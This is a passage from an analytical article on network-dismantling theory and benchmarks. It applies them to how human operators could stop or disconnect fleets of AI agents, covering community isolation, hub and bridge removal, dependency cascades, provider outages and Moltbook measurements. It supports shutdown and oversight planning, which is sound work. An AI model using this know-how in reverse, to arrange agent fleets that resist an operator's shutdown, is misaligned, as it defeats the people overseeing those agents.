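Isolating the communities cuts the 2,500 links between them, which are 11% of the fleet's 22,500 links, and stops no agents. Each community keeps its mean internal degree of 4, so about 980 of its 1,000 agents remain connected. The largest connected group is then about 9.8% of the fleet, which just meets a 10% target, but isolation alone would not meet a 1% target. An operator who missed 1% of the external links would leave 25 in place, and these would probably keep about 9,800 agents connected in a single component.

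Each command that removes a community shrinks the largest connected component by about a tenth of the fleet. About 4,900 agents are still connected to one another after five commands, and about 1,960 after eight. It takes nine commands to bring the largest component below 10% of the fleet, at about 980 agents, and by then the operator has stopped 9,000 agents, or 90% of the fleet. Random removal would reach the same target by stopping about 72% of the fleet, and hub removal by stopping about 41%.

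| Intervention | Agents stopped | Stops or cuts | Largest piece | Agents still running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random removal | 7,780 | 7,780 | No giant component | 2,220 |
| Hub removal | 4,190 | 4,190 | No giant component | 5,810 |
| Bridge removal, every bridge node | 3,930 | 3,930 | 535 | 6,070 |
| Bridge removal, one end of each link | 1,730 | 1,730 | 790 | 8,270 |
| Community isolation | 0 | 2,500 | 980 | 10,000 |
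| Community removal | 9,000 | 9 | 980 | 1,000 |

Removing whole communities does little to break up the rest of the fleet per agent stopped, because most of the links it destroys are between agents in the same community. Stopping the first community removes 2,000 internal links and only 500 external ones, so the agents outside lose few links and stay connected. Random removal thins out every community at once, and eventually they all break apart.

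The 90% figure hardly depends on the number of communities. With 100 communities of 100 agents, the operator would have to stop about 90 communities, as long as the remaining ten were still linked to each other. The figure does depend on the pattern of links between communities. If ten communities of 1,000 agents formed a ring, with external links only between neighbours, stopping every second community would leave five separate pieces of about 980 agents. Five commands and 5,000 stops would then be enough, although hub removal needs fewer stops.

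The last column of the table may matter most to someone who wants the agents to stop running. Of the ways to separate the fleet by stopping agents, stopping one end of each external link requires stopping by far the fewest, but it leaves 8,270 agents running in teams of nearly 800. Stopping nine communities with one command each leaves 1,000 agents running. If the malfunction is confined to one community, one command can end it while the other 9,000 agents continue. These counts assume that a single command can stop a whole community. Otherwise, removing nine communities takes 9,000 commands and offers little advantage.

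### When one coordinator holds each community together

If each community now has a coordinator that carries all of its internal and external links, the community's 999 workers communicate only with the coordinator, and the ten coordinators communicate with each other. The fleet then has 9,990 internal links and 45 external ones. Each coordinator has 1,008 links and each worker has one.

Stopping nine coordinators leaves one team of 1,000 still connected, and stopping the tenth leaves 9,990 workers with no links. Stopping these ten agents, or 0.1% of the fleet, has the same effect as stopping thousands in the first fleet. The hubs are also the bridge nodes, so ranking agents by degree, betweenness or external links picks out the same ten.

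Isolating the communities also takes little work in this fleet, at 45 cuts, but it leaves ten complete teams with their coordinators. Stopping nine whole communities stops 9,000 agents. Stopping only their nine coordinators leaves a largest piece of the same size, but the other 8,991 workers keep running.

The result depends on the workers having no other links. Suppose they keep an average of four links with each other, as in the first fleet, and the coordinators carry all 2,500 external links. Each coordinator then has about 500 external links. Stopping all ten still separates the communities, but it leaves ten teams of about 980 workers whose members can still communicate with each other.

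### Removing a contiguous group from other networks

Localized attack is closely related to community removal. In *Percolation of localized attack on complex networks*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2014) remove a randomly chosen node, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Their networks have no communities, so the removed nodes form a growing hole in an otherwise uniform network.

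A localized attack spreads along links, so it soon removes well-connected nodes, which helps to break up the network. But only the nodes at the edge of the removed region have links to the rest, so removing those deep inside it does no further damage. In Poisson networks the two effects cancel exactly, and localized attack has the same threshold as random removal, which is again 78% of nodes at a mean degree of 4.5.

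In a network where every node has the same degree k, there are no hubs to swallow, and only the second effect remains. The critical removal fraction is then

f_c = 1 − (k − 1)^(−k/(k − 2))

compared with 1 − 1/(k − 1) for random removal. With k = 4, a localized attack has to remove 89% of the nodes and a random one 67%. For any k above 2, the localized threshold is at least 86%. On a large square lattice, Shao and colleagues note, an attacker has to remove essentially everything.

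In a scale-free network, localized attack can need fewer or more removals than random attack. It needs fewer when the tail of the degree distribution is heavy enough, because the removed region then includes so many hubs, and more when the tail is lighter. The degree exponent at which the comparison reverses depends on the mean degree and on the smallest and largest degrees, so an operator can't use one value for every network.

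The fleet of ten communities is an extreme case of the second effect, because each community has many agents but few links to the rest of the fleet. That explains why community removal requires stopping 90% of the agents, compared with 78% for a localized attack on a Poisson network with the same mean degree. The scale-free result suggests that community removal should work better if the stopped communities contain agents that connect much of the fleet. This is an extrapolation, since Shao and colleagues didn't test networks with communities.

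### When stopping one community brings down others

So far, we have assumed that an agent keeps working unless someone stops it. But if agents depend on each other, stopping one can also stop others. *Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links* (Bashan, Parshani and Havlin, 2011) models this by dividing a network into dependency groups of s nodes. If any node in a group fails, the whole group fails. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the giant component. One failure can therefore cut off other nodes, whose groups then fail and cut off more nodes.

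For a Poisson network with mean degree k, the threshold comes from two equations. The first gives u, an intermediate quantity, at the point of collapse:

u = exp[(u − 1)/(su)], with u below 1

The second gives the critical removal fraction:

f_c = 1 − [ksu(1 − u)^(s−1)]^(−1/s)

At a mean degree of 4.5, these equations give the following random losses needed for collapse.

| Size of dependency group | Critical removal fraction |
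| --- | --- |
| 1 (no dependency) | 78% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |

For groups of nine or more, the threshold reaches zero, and a single failure collapses the network. The collapse is abrupt for every group size of two or more. Bashan and colleagues found that, for the same average group size, networks were sturdier when sizes varied widely.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions that may make a fleet look easier to disable than it is. The model scatters the groups at random across the network, but agents that depend on each other are probably often in the same community. If a whole group is inside one community, its failure removes agents in one place, and the damage may not spread as far. The model also treats an agent as failed once it loses contact with the giant component, although an agent with a task it can finish alone would carry on.

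Grouping can protect a network if the members of each group share their connections. Wang, Zhou and Hu (2018), in *Group percolation in interdependent networks*, merge each group into a single "super-node" that inherits all its members' links, so a member that has lost its own links survives through the others'. Their example is a group of mobile devices that share an internet connection. They studied pairs of networks that depend on each other and found that grouping could raise resilience considerably, though the eventual collapse was always abrupt. An operator would have to know whether a team's members fail together or share connections before expecting that stopping one would stop the others.

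The closest theory to removing one community from a dependent system comes from work on infrastructure. In *Spreading of localized attacks on spatial multiplex networks with a community structure*, Vaknin, Gross and colleagues (2019) model a country as a square grid of cities. The same nodes belong to two networks, such as transport and communications, and a node works only if it is in the giant component of both. Nodes are densely linked within each city, and links between cities join only neighbours. In a fleet, the two networks might be messages and access to shared files.

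A Poisson system of this kind collapses without any attack if the mean degree in each network is below about 2.4554. Bashan and colleagues' equations give the same minimum for pairs, because each node in one network depends on its counterpart in the other. Just above the minimum, a small hole can bring down the whole system. In a simulation with 225 cities, a mean degree of 2.5 and 40% of links external, the smallest hole that did this had a radius of 0.57 city widths and covered about the area of one city, or less than half a percent of the country. For a long time only a few nodes near the hole failed at each step, and then the collapse spread quickly to the edges.

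*Cascading failures in anisotropic interdependent networks of spatial modular structures* directly tests community removal in a system of 441 communities with mean degrees of 2.48, 2.49 and 2.50. Removing one community caused total collapse for some patterns of external links and only local damage for others. Removing a community takes links from its neighbours, and collapse becomes possible when this pushes their mean degree below 2.4554. For the same area, removing communities in a row did more damage than removing them in a circle or ellipse, because a row cuts more links to the rest of the network.

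The fleet of ten communities is far from this state. Even if it had a second network with the same degrees and every agent needed both, each community's internal degree of 4 would be enough to sustain it without outside help. If the operator stopped nine communities, about 96% of the agents in the tenth would still work. Stopping one community can collapse the whole system only if the system has almost no spare links. Vaknin and colleagues consider this realistic for infrastructure because redundancy costs money, but it is doubtful for software agents, which can often add a connection cheaply.

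Vaknin and colleagues also found that, for the same mean degree, systems with fewer external links were harder to bring down, because failures had fewer routes between communities. They offer this as an explanation for islanding, the practice of splitting a power grid into nearly self-sufficient parts to contain a blackout. An operator who wants to stop one community and keep the others working should therefore isolate it before stopping it, but should leave the external links in place if the aim is for the failure to spread.

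### Teams that fail before the network does

Communities can also overlap, as when one agent works for several teams. In *Robustness and modular structure in networks*, Bagrow, Lehmann and Ahn (2011) ask whether such teams stop working together before the network of agents falls apart. They track a network of agents, linked if they share a team, and a network of teams, linked if they share an agent. A team fails when too few of its original members remain, but its surviving members keep running.

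In their simplest case, every agent belongs to three teams, every team has three members, and a team needs all three to function. Let p be the share of agents still running after random removal. An agent reached through one team belongs to two other teams, each with two other members, so it leads to an average of 4p further running agents. The network of agents has a giant component if 4p is above 1, so it breaks into small pieces once 75% of the agents have been removed.

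When an intact team is reached through one of its members, its other two members each belong to two other teams, so it can lead to four more. Each of those is intact only if both of its other members are running, which has probability p². The network of intact teams therefore has a giant component only if 4p² is above 1, and it breaks up when 50% of the agents are gone. When between 50% and 75% are gone, most of the surviving agents might still be able to reach one another, but the intact teams no longer form a large connected network.

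The gap grows as teams need a larger share of their members to function. It also persisted under most of the changes Bagrow and colleagues made to the model, including deleting links within teams, removing well-connected agents preferentially, and letting a team work as long as four members remained. When team sizes had a heavier tail, the network of agents became sturdier, but the network of teams became more fragile.

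In four real networks, covering metabolism, protein interactions, web pages and brain activity, the modules also separated before the network did. An algorithm for detecting overlapping communities identified the modules, and a module counted as failed when fewer than 70% of its members remained. However, these modules are communities found in the links, and nobody measured whether the cells or the brain had stopped functioning when the modules separated.

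If a fleet can do harm only through complete teams, the percolation threshold may greatly overstate how many agents must be removed. In Tomašev and colleagues' example, four agents produced the financial report. If nobody can replace a missing member, randomly removing 30% of a fleet leaves such a team intact with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. The ten-community fleet would still be connected after that removal, since its random-removal threshold is 78%. If the remaining agents can recruit substitutes, breaking up teams loses most of its advantage over breaking up the network.

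### Agents that share a provider

A group of agents may also stop together because they run on the same provider's servers or use the same software, even if they never communicate. *Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks* (Krause, Danziger and Zlatić, 2015) models this by giving every node one colour, which stands for its owner, location or other weakness. All nodes of a colour can fail at once. Two nodes are colour-avoiding connected if, for every colour, some path between them has no intermediate node of that colour. The path can be different for each colour.

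To find the largest group connected in this way, they delete all nodes of one colour, find the largest component of what remains, and add back any deleted node directly linked to that component. They repeat this for every colour and keep only the nodes that were in the resulting set each time.

Krause and colleagues applied the method to a map of 49,743 Internet routers, coloured by country. They found that 26,228, or 53%, could communicate while avoiding any one country. The share was 89% for routers registered in Russia and 25% for those in the United States, partly because the United States had so many routers that they were hard to avoid.

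This method assumes that the two nodes at the ends of a path are safe even when their own colour fails. That assumption suits eavesdropping, the method's main application, better than shutdown. In *On the complexity of color-avoiding site and bond percolation*, Molontay and Varga (2018) distinguish this strong definition from a weak one, in which a pair automatically passes the test for a colour if either node has that colour. They recommend the weak definition when an attack destroys the nodes. Finding the largest group is also easier under the weak definition. It takes polynomial time, whereas under the strong definition the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

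If each provider's agents are spread at random through the network, shutting down a provider is the same as deleting random nodes, so whether the network can survive losing any one provider depends on the largest provider's share. *Color-avoiding percolation* (Krause, Danziger and Zlatić, 2016) gives the critical share for a Poisson network as (k − 1)/k, where k is the mean degree, which is also the threshold for random removal. At a mean degree of 4.5, one provider would have to run more than 78% of the agents before its shutdown destroyed the giant component.

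Shutting down two smaller providers at once could break up the fleet. If one runs 50% of the agents and the other runs 30%, with both sets scattered at random, shutting down either provider alone leaves a giant component, but shutting down both removes 80% of the agents and destroys it. If the first provider's agents came back before the second shut down, the fleet would never break up. Krause and colleagues found a similar contrast with the same two shares. Avoiding each colour separately reduced connectivity only a little more than avoiding the larger colour alone, but avoiding both together reduced it sharply.

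When a provider stops all its agents, it does much more damage to coordination if they are scattered across the fleet than if they make up whole communities. Suppose a provider runs 8,000 agents in the fleet of ten communities and stops them all with one command. If they are scattered at random, the 2,000 survivors have a mean degree of only 0.9 and are left in small fragments. If they make up eight whole communities, about 1,960 of the 2,000 survivors are still connected.

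A real fleet may well fall between these cases, with one provider dominant in each community and a few agents on others. *Critical field-exponents for secure message-passing in modular networks* (Shekhtman, Danziger and colleagues, 2017) models two communities with a mean internal degree of 4, each dominated by a different colour. Without external links, the giant colour-avoiding component vanishes when the dominant colour reaches 75% of each community. With any external links, part of it survives at that point, because agents whose own community has broken up can still communicate through the other one. Even a few external links help considerably, because the surviving share grows with the square root of the mean external degree. Dong and colleagues found the same square-root law for the number of bridge nodes.

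That suggests cutting the external links before a dominant provider shuts down its agents, so that the survivors cannot regroup through another community. The benefit may be smaller than in the model, because Shekhtman and colleagues use the strong definition and count nodes of the failed colour as possible senders and receivers. In a shutdown, those agents would no longer be running.

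## What do tests on simulated and real networks show?

In most published tests on networks with strong communities, removing bridge nodes breaks up the network in fewer removals than removing hubs, sometimes less than a third as many. However, many of these tests use a weak version of hub removal that ranks the hubs once and never updates the ranking as nodes are removed. In the tests that include both, removing nodes by betweenness and recalculating it after every removal works about as well as removing bridge nodes, or better, and doesn't require knowing which nodes belong to which community.

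### Changing the communities but not the degrees

A static ranking scores every node once, on the intact network, and the operator works down the list. An adaptive ranking recalculates the scores after every removal. Choosing between static and adaptive ranking matters about as much as choosing between hubs and bridge nodes.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Modularity affects the robustness of scale-free model and real-world social networks*, compared static degree with static betweenness while varying only the communities. They built scale-free networks of 10,000 nodes and about 40,000 links and assigned the nodes at random to five communities. They then moved one end of some of the links between communities, so that both ends lay in the same community. This left the degree distribution almost unchanged, so the hubs were just as large in the modular networks as in the others. (Their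 "average degree" of 4 is the number of links per node, so the mean degree in the usual sense is 8.)

Without communities, removing nodes by degree destroyed the giant component after 38% of the nodes were gone, while removing them by betweenness took 44%. Betweenness worked better only after Nguyen and colleagues had moved about 98% of the links between communities, which left about 640 of them, or 1.6% of all links.

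That condition is much stricter than the one calculated earlier for Poisson networks with the same mean degree, where bridge removal matched hub removal when about 13% of links crossed between communities. The difference probably has two causes. Hub removal is much more effective in a scale-free network, where it needs to remove 38% of the nodes instead of 65%. A betweenness ranking also gives high scores to hubs, so some of its removals target hubs rather than bridges.

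Varying the number of communities from 2 to 20, or changing the density of links, barely moved the point at which the network became fragile to removal by betweenness ranking. Fragility depended on the share of links between communities. When that share fell below about 4%, the largest component collapsed abruptly under both rankings.

The crossover at 1.6% corresponds to a modularity of about 0.78, but that number doesn't apply to other fleets. This is because modularity cannot exceed 1 − 1/n in a network of n equal communities, so the limit is 0.8 for five communities and 0.5 for two. The fourteen-agent fleet, at 0.46, is close to its limit, and removing one bridge node splits it in half. The share of links that cross between communities is a better guide than modularity.

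Nguyen and colleagues also applied the betweenness ranking to 12 real social networks, including Facebook pages, stock correlations and emails. They measured the average size of the largest component over the whole removal process. In their fitted line, this average falls from about 0.29 at a modularity of 0.3 to 0.16 at 0.8, so more modular networks were more vulnerable to this attack. The fit doesn't show whether removing nodes by degree would have been more or less effective on the same networks.

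### Comparing bridge removal with the best possible attack

A computer can try every possible attack on a very small network. de Abreu, Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves (2018), in *Empirical determination of the optimum attack for fragmentation of modular networks*, generated 157 networks of 100 nodes with modularity between 0.57 and 0.85. They tested all of the roughly 75 million ways to remove five nodes from each network, which took about 45 minutes per network. They estimated that a network of 200 nodes would take a day.

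Removing five well-chosen nodes can badly fragment a network. In one network with a modularity of 0.76, removing the best five nodes left a largest component of 39 nodes, and in another with a modularity of 0.81 it left only 21. Removing five nodes at random had about a one-in-a-million chance of reducing the largest component to 20 nodes or fewer.

De Abreu and colleagues then tested three practical methods: adaptive betweenness, static bridge removal and collective influence. Collective influence extends degree by multiplying a node's number of links, minus one, by the sum of the same quantity for the nodes a fixed distance away. At a modularity below about 0.7, none of the three did much better than random removal, even though far better attacks existed. Above that, adaptive betweenness did best. At the highest modularity, adaptive betweenness and bridge removal both came very close to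 the optimum, and collective influence fell behind.

This is good evidence that removing bridge nodes can be nearly the best possible attack on a small fleet with clear teams. It is weaker evidence about removing hubs, because the networks had no significant hubs, with a mean degree of 3 and a maximum of 6. In most cases, five removals were too few to destroy the giant component, so the test measures early damage and doesn't give a critical removal fraction.

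### Real networks where bridge nodes matter

Requião da Cunha and colleagues tested bridge removal on ten real networks and compared it with removal by static betweenness. Their most striking result came from the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes. Removing 164 bridge nodes, about 3% of the grid, left no connected piece larger than 197 nodes, or 4% of the original. Removing the same number of nodes by degree or betweenness left more than 3,800 nodes still connected.

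Bridge removal's gain over static betweenness was scored from 0 to 1 by multiplying two fractions: how much smaller the largest component was after the same number of removals, and the share of removals saved in reaching the same size. The power grid scored 0.77, which implies that betweenness needed about five times as many removals. Other networks scored much lower.

| Network | Modularity | Links between communities | Largest community | Gain from bridge removal |
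| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US power grid | 0.81 | 3.4% | 4% | 0.77 |
| European roads | 0.77 | 7.3% | 6% | 0.71 |
| Twitter | 0.85 | 7.5% | 6% | 0.36 |
| US airports | 0.35 | 36% | 31% | 0.22 |
| Facebook | 0.80 | 1.2% | 26% | 0.12 |

The Facebook network had nearly the same modularity as the power grid and fewer crossing links, but bridge removal gained almost nothing. Requião da Cunha and colleagues explain that its communities were weakly connected internally. Most members were connected only to one or a few central users, who also made up most of the bridge nodes, as in the fleet of ten coordinators. The ratio κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ distinguishes the two cases well, at about 4 for the power grid and about 256 for Facebook.

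In five of the ten networks, the largest community held more than 14% of the nodes, so an operator with a 10% target would probably have needed another method after separating the communities.

The same study includes one of the few tests of community isolation. Cutting links instead of removing nodes left the largest component nearly unchanged at first, but it shrank abruptly once whole communities separated. Separating all the communities required cutting about 224 links on the power grid and more than a third of all links on the US airport network, where the gain over a ranking of links by betweenness was only 0.06. An operator who plans to isolate teams should therefore count the links between them first.

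### Bridge removal against degree

Musciotto and Miccichè compared their version of bridge removal with removal by degree. The thresholds below are fractions of all nodes removed.

| Network | Nodes | By links to other communities | By degree | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film actors, 20 yearly networks | 13,402–35,287 | 0.05–0.09 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.27–0.59 |
| European airports | 1,390 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
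| Emails at a research institution | 1,005 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Random scale-free networks | 500 | 0.13–0.53 | 0.15–0.56 | 0.87–0.995 |

The random scale-free networks serve as a control, because they have hubs but no real communities. An algorithm still divided them into 10 to 14 groups, and ranking nodes by their links between these groups worked only slightly better than ranking them by degree. Musciotto and Miccichè conclude that the method's advantage depends on communities that are stronger than chance would produce.

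The advantage is largest in the film actor network, possibly because of how the network was built. It links any two actors who appeared in the same film, so an actor whose only film had a cast of 100 has 99 links. Removing that actor separates nobody, because the rest of the cast are still linked to each other. A network built from a log of agents' group chats would have the same feature if it linked every two participants in a chat. An agent's degree would then mostly measure the size of the chats it had joined.

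Two features of the comparison favour bridge removal. The method is adaptive because it finds the communities again after every removal, but Musciotto and Miccichè don't say whether they also recalculated degrees. They also place the threshold where the second-largest component peaks in size. A method that splits a network into large parts can reach that point earlier than one that shrinks it gradually, while the parts are still large. In the fourteen-agent fleet, stopping G leaves components of seven and six agents. The second-largest component can't exceed six, so the threshold would be one removal, or 7%, with half of the fleet still connected.

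The choice of algorithm for finding communities made little difference. In the 2009 actor network, two common algorithms, Leiden and Louvain, gave thresholds of 8.7% and 9.0%. In the email network they gave 34.0% and 34.1%, and removing nodes by betweenness also took about 34%. The adaptive procedure was slow, taking 11 days on a 24-core computer to dismantle the combined actor network of 274,507 nodes.

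Wandelt, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Community Detection Boosts Network Dismantling on Real-World Networks*, developed a faster method that finds the communities only once. Like Masuda, they work on a coarse network in which each node is a community. They choose which links in this network to break, then remove the nodes at the ends of the corresponding links in the original network, starting with those of highest degree. Once no links between communities are left, they remove the remaining nodes in order of degree.

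The study tested more than 40 versions on 609 real networks of up to 1,000 nodes, then a few of them on nine larger networks, one with more than a million nodes. The score was again the average size of the largest component during the attack. Community-based methods had the best score on six of the nine larger networks. On a Twitter network of 81,306 nodes, they took a few minutes and scored nearly twice as well as two established methods that took about ten hours.

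The three losses were on a map of the Internet and two scientific co-authorship networks. The established methods also won on simulated scale-free networks, which have no planted communities. This agrees with Musciotto and Miccichè's control.

Wandelt and colleagues found that identifying the communities correctly mattered more than the order in which they were separated. In a test with two dense groups joined by ten links, the attack became steadily less effective as more nodes were assigned to the wrong group. The small differences between Leiden and Louvain fit this result, since two good algorithms will usually find similar communities. Wandelt and colleagues also found that two cruder algorithms did noticeably worse.

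### How much recalculation matters

The only degree ranking in Wandelt and colleagues' test on large networks was static, which is an easy method to beat. In the *NetBreaker* benchmark, Yang and colleagues ran 30 methods on 185 networks. Reducing the largest component to 10% of the original network required removing a median of 20.0% of the nodes with static degree and 16.1% with adaptive degree. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, adaptive degree would mean stopping about 39 fewer agents, without using any information about communities.

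Recalculating the ranking helps because each removal changes the network. For example, if two hubs share most of their neighbours, and most of these neighbours have no other links, removing the first hub cuts off few nodes because the second still connects them. With a static ranking, we may remove hubs in a part of the network that has already become disconnected, while an adaptive ranking reflects the drop in their degrees.

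The medians suggest that recalculation alone reduces the removals needed by about a fifth. The airports' ratio of 0.83 is no better than that, so recalculation might explain all of bridge removal's advantage there if the rival ranking was not recalculated. The ratios for film actors are much too low for recalculation alone to explain, and the email network's 0.74 is a little too low.

Betweenness gains even more from recalculation. In *NetBreaker*, static betweenness needed a median of 23.4%, more than static degree, but adaptive betweenness needed only 10.3%. Wandelt, Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 13 methods on 600 simulated and 20 real networks in *A comparative analysis of approaches to network-dismantling* (2018). Their explanation is that removing a few nodes can redirect shortest paths across the whole network, while removing one node lowers each neighbour's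 degree by only one. Requião da Cunha and colleagues chose static betweenness as their baseline because earlier work had found it the most efficient method on real networks, but these later benchmarks suggest it was a weak one.

*Performance of attack strategies on modular networks* (Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2018) compared a static version of bridge removal with adaptive degree and adaptive betweenness, which update their rankings as nodes are removed. On ten simulated networks of 1,000 nodes, with modularity from 0.62 to 0.93, bridge removal became clearly more effective than adaptive degree as modularity increased. In the most modular networks, it was about as effective as adaptive betweenness. It also did more damage than adaptive degree on the European power grid, which has 1,494 nodes and a modularity of 0.89. The advantage of bridge removal over hub removal in strongly modular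 networks therefore doesn't depend on an outdated ranking of hubs.

Their headline figures need more caution. They measure "performance" as 1 divided by the product of computing time and the average size of the largest component, so a method that is equally destructive but six times as fast scores six times as high. On the European grid, bridge removal scored 15.65, compared with 2.73 for adaptive betweenness and 1.59 for adaptive degree. Computing time hardly matters to an operator with a fleet of 1,000 agents if each stop takes minutes to authorise. The calculation for bridge removal also ends when the communities separate, so it leaves out the communities still intact at that point.

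In the 2018 benchmark by Wandelt and colleagues, adaptive betweenness produced the most damaging attack in 70–80% of cases. A community-based method similar to Requião da Cunha and colleagues' was rarely the best, although many of the simulated networks were shapes such as grids, wheels and trees, where communities mean little. In a separate test, Wandelt and colleagues compared the two methods directly on networks of varying modularity. The community-based method came close when modularity was high but never significantly beat adaptive betweenness.

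Adaptive betweenness is so slow on large networks that it finished on only 67% of the *NetBreaker* networks and on none with 100,000 nodes or more. Its median of 10.3% therefore comes from an easier set of networks than the medians of faster methods. The smaller networks are probably the relevant ones for fleets. On networks of fewer than 10,000 nodes, adaptive betweenness had a slightly better average rank than BPD, which had the best average rank overall.

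### Rivals that work by breaking loops

BPD and CoreHD, two of the strongest methods in *NetBreaker*, first break all the loops in a network. This leaves a set of trees, which a few more removals break into small pieces. CoreHD repeatedly sets aside nodes with fewer than two links until every remaining node has at least two. The remaining network, called the 2-core, contains all the loops. CoreHD then removes the node with the most links in the 2-core, recalculates the core and repeats until no loops remain. BPD (belief propagation-guided decimation) passes probabilities between neighbouring nodes to estimate which ones belong to the smallest set that would break every loop, and removes the likeliest first. Generalized network dismantling (GND) instead uses spectral partitioning. It uses an eigenvector of a matrix describing the network to find a weak cut that divides the network in two,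 chooses a small set of nodes that touches every link across the cut, and then divides the pieces again.

After breaking the loops and any large trees, CoreHD restores every node it can without exceeding the target size. This step, called reinsertion, can turn a hub attack into a bridge attack. With a target of 50% in the fourteen-agent fleet, CoreHD first removes the orchestrators A and H because they have the most links. It then removes G or I, and finally one more worker to break the last loop. If it removed G, reinsertion restores the other three, since none of them would reconnect the two teams. This leaves only G stopped, the same result that bridge removal would have reached with a map of the teams.

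GND comes closest to using communities. It chooses nodes along each cut, much like the method of stopping one agent per external link. But it divides the network in two whether or not real communities exist, and its cuts need not follow community boundaries. As Yang and colleagues describe them, none of the 30 methods in *NetBreaker* starts by detecting communities.

The table gives medians for some of the methods. The area under the largest-component curve is measured up to the 10% target, and smaller is better. The largest single drop is the biggest share of the network that one removal separated from the largest component.

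| Method | Nodes removed | Area | Largest single drop | Networks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 77.3% | 0.397 | 2% | 100% |
| Static betweenness | 23.4% | 0.121 | 5% | 87% |
| Static degree | 20.0% | 0.108 | 5% | 100% |
| Adaptive degree | 16.1% | 0.089 | 5% | 100% |
| GND | 14.7% | 0.071 | 13% | 93% |
| Explosive immunization | 11.9% | 0.065 | 9% | 99.5% |
| GND with reinsertion | 11.7% | 0.101 | 33% | 93% |
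| CoreHD | 10.7% | 0.082 | 18% | 100% |
| BPD | 10.7% | 0.077 | 17% | 98% |
| Adaptive betweenness | 10.3% | 0.054 | 19% | 67% |

CoreHD and BPD need about half as many removals as static degree, and both had median running times under two seconds. A new method that beats static degree by 20% or 30% may therefore still be far from the best available. Twelve methods used machine learning, but none of them both achieved top results and succeeded on every network.

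Nobody has compared bridge removal with CoreHD or BPD across a benchmark of this size. Wandelt and colleagues' 2020 study allows an indirect comparison because it included Min-Sum, which breaks loops as CoreHD and BPD do. Min-Sum needed a median removal of 10.9% in *NetBreaker*. In the 2020 study, community-based methods had a better average component size than Min-Sum on most of the large networks. They may not reach a 10% target with fewer removals, though, because Min-Sum is designed to reach the target rather than to cause early damage.

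### Different measures have different winners

In the table, reinsertion improves GND's count from 14.7% to 11.7% but worsens its area from 0.071 to 0.101, so the choice of measure determines which version looks better. Reinsertion restores nodes that don't have to be removed to reach the final target, including some whose removal would have broken up the network earlier. The network then stays mostly connected until the last few removals split it.

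CoreHD and BPD also work this way to some extent. They rank first and second on the number of removals, but explosive immunization has the best average rank on area. It starts with an empty network, adds nodes in an order that delays the growth of a large component, and then removes them in reverse order.

For an operator who is certain to finish the list, the best method is the one that needs the fewest removals. If someone might withdraw permission halfway through, or the agents might notice and respond, the area under the curve of largest-component size against removals matters more. For example, an operator who expects to make only half of the planned stops could do better with explosive immunization than with CoreHD, even though the full list for explosive immunization is slightly longer.

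Yang and colleagues also calculated a third measure, the share of node pairs that could still reach each other, averaged over all removals up to the target. Random removal had the fifth-lowest average of 30 methods, even though it takes most of the nodes before it reaches the target. A likely reason is that slower methods average over more steps, and many of the extra steps come when few nodes remain and the share of connected pairs is already low. Minimising this average would therefore favour methods that stop more agents than necessary.

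### Road maps and social networks

A method that works well on one type of network can do poorly on another. Artime and colleagues compared 13 methods on real networks, using the area until the 10% target, and expressed each result as a percentage of the best result on that network, so lower is better. Adaptive degree averaged 123% on social networks, slightly better than CoreHD's 129%. On technological networks, adaptive degree averaged 545%, compared with 134.5% for CoreHD and 139% for GND with reinsertion.

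Roads and power grids account for most of that gap. On the San Francisco road network, adaptive degree left an area 12 times as large as the best method did. On one power grid, adaptive degree left an area four times as large as GND did, and static betweenness left one five times as large. But on one map of the Internet, which Artime and colleagues also class as technological, adaptive degree was only 17% worse than the best method. Degree and static betweenness therefore do unusually badly on power grids, the type of network where bridge removal had some of its most impressive wins.

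Geography is a plausible explanation. Roads and power lines mostly join nearby places, so few nodes have many links, and a small number of crossings connect whole regions. A hub ranking therefore identifies very few useful targets in such a network, while a method that looks for weak cuts can find the crossings between regions.

Magelinski and colleagues found a similar contrast among methods that all use communities. They ranked nodes by modularity vitality, which is how much a network's modularity would fall if the node were removed. Bridge nodes have negative values because modularity would rise without them. On the Pennsylvania road network of about a million nodes, removing the 1.6% of nodes with the lowest values reduced the largest component to less than 1% of its original size. The next-best community-based measure was less than an eighth as effective.

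None of the community-based attacks that were tested on a large Twitter network from discussion of the 2019 Canadian election were effective. By contrast, Wandelt and colleagues' community-based methods did well on a Twitter network with 81,306 nodes and a modularity above 0.9. Two networks from the same platform can therefore respond in opposite ways, depending on what their links represent and how the data was collected.

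Communication between agents probably resembles a Twitter conversation more than a road network, since software agents can contact distant partners as easily as near ones. Their messages therefore don't have to pass through a few bridge nodes, although an operator may design a fleet that way. Whether hubs or bridge nodes are the better target depends on the links in actual agent networks. Researchers have begun to measure these links and to test the networks by removing nodes.

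## Are AI agent networks built around hubs, communities or both?

The AI agent networks that researchers have measured have both hubs and communities. On Moltbook, the most studied of them, most comment links connect different communities, so removing hubs should work better than removing bridges. Nobody has tested this directly. The only published removal experiment on a measured agent network ranked agents by their links and ignored communities. In several fleets, the most important hub is a forum, a message board or a registry, which a graph of agents leaves out.

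### Removing accounts from Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site that launched on 28 January 2026. AI agents post and comment in topic forums, and humans are supposed to only watch. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues collected 235,572 posts and about 1.54 million comments from 39,924 accounts for *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026). They drew a link from each commenter to the post's author. An account's in-degree is the number of accounts that commented on its posts, and its out-degree is the number of accounts whose posts it commented on.

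If we ignore the direction of links, 99.9% of the accounts belonged to one component. Its core consisted of 343 accounts (0.9% of the total), each with at least 102 links to others in the core. Sodano and colleagues removed accounts either at random or in order of in-degree or out-degree. The table gives the size of the largest component as a fraction of its original size.

| Accounts removed | Most that could remain | Random | By in-degree | By out-degree |
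| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

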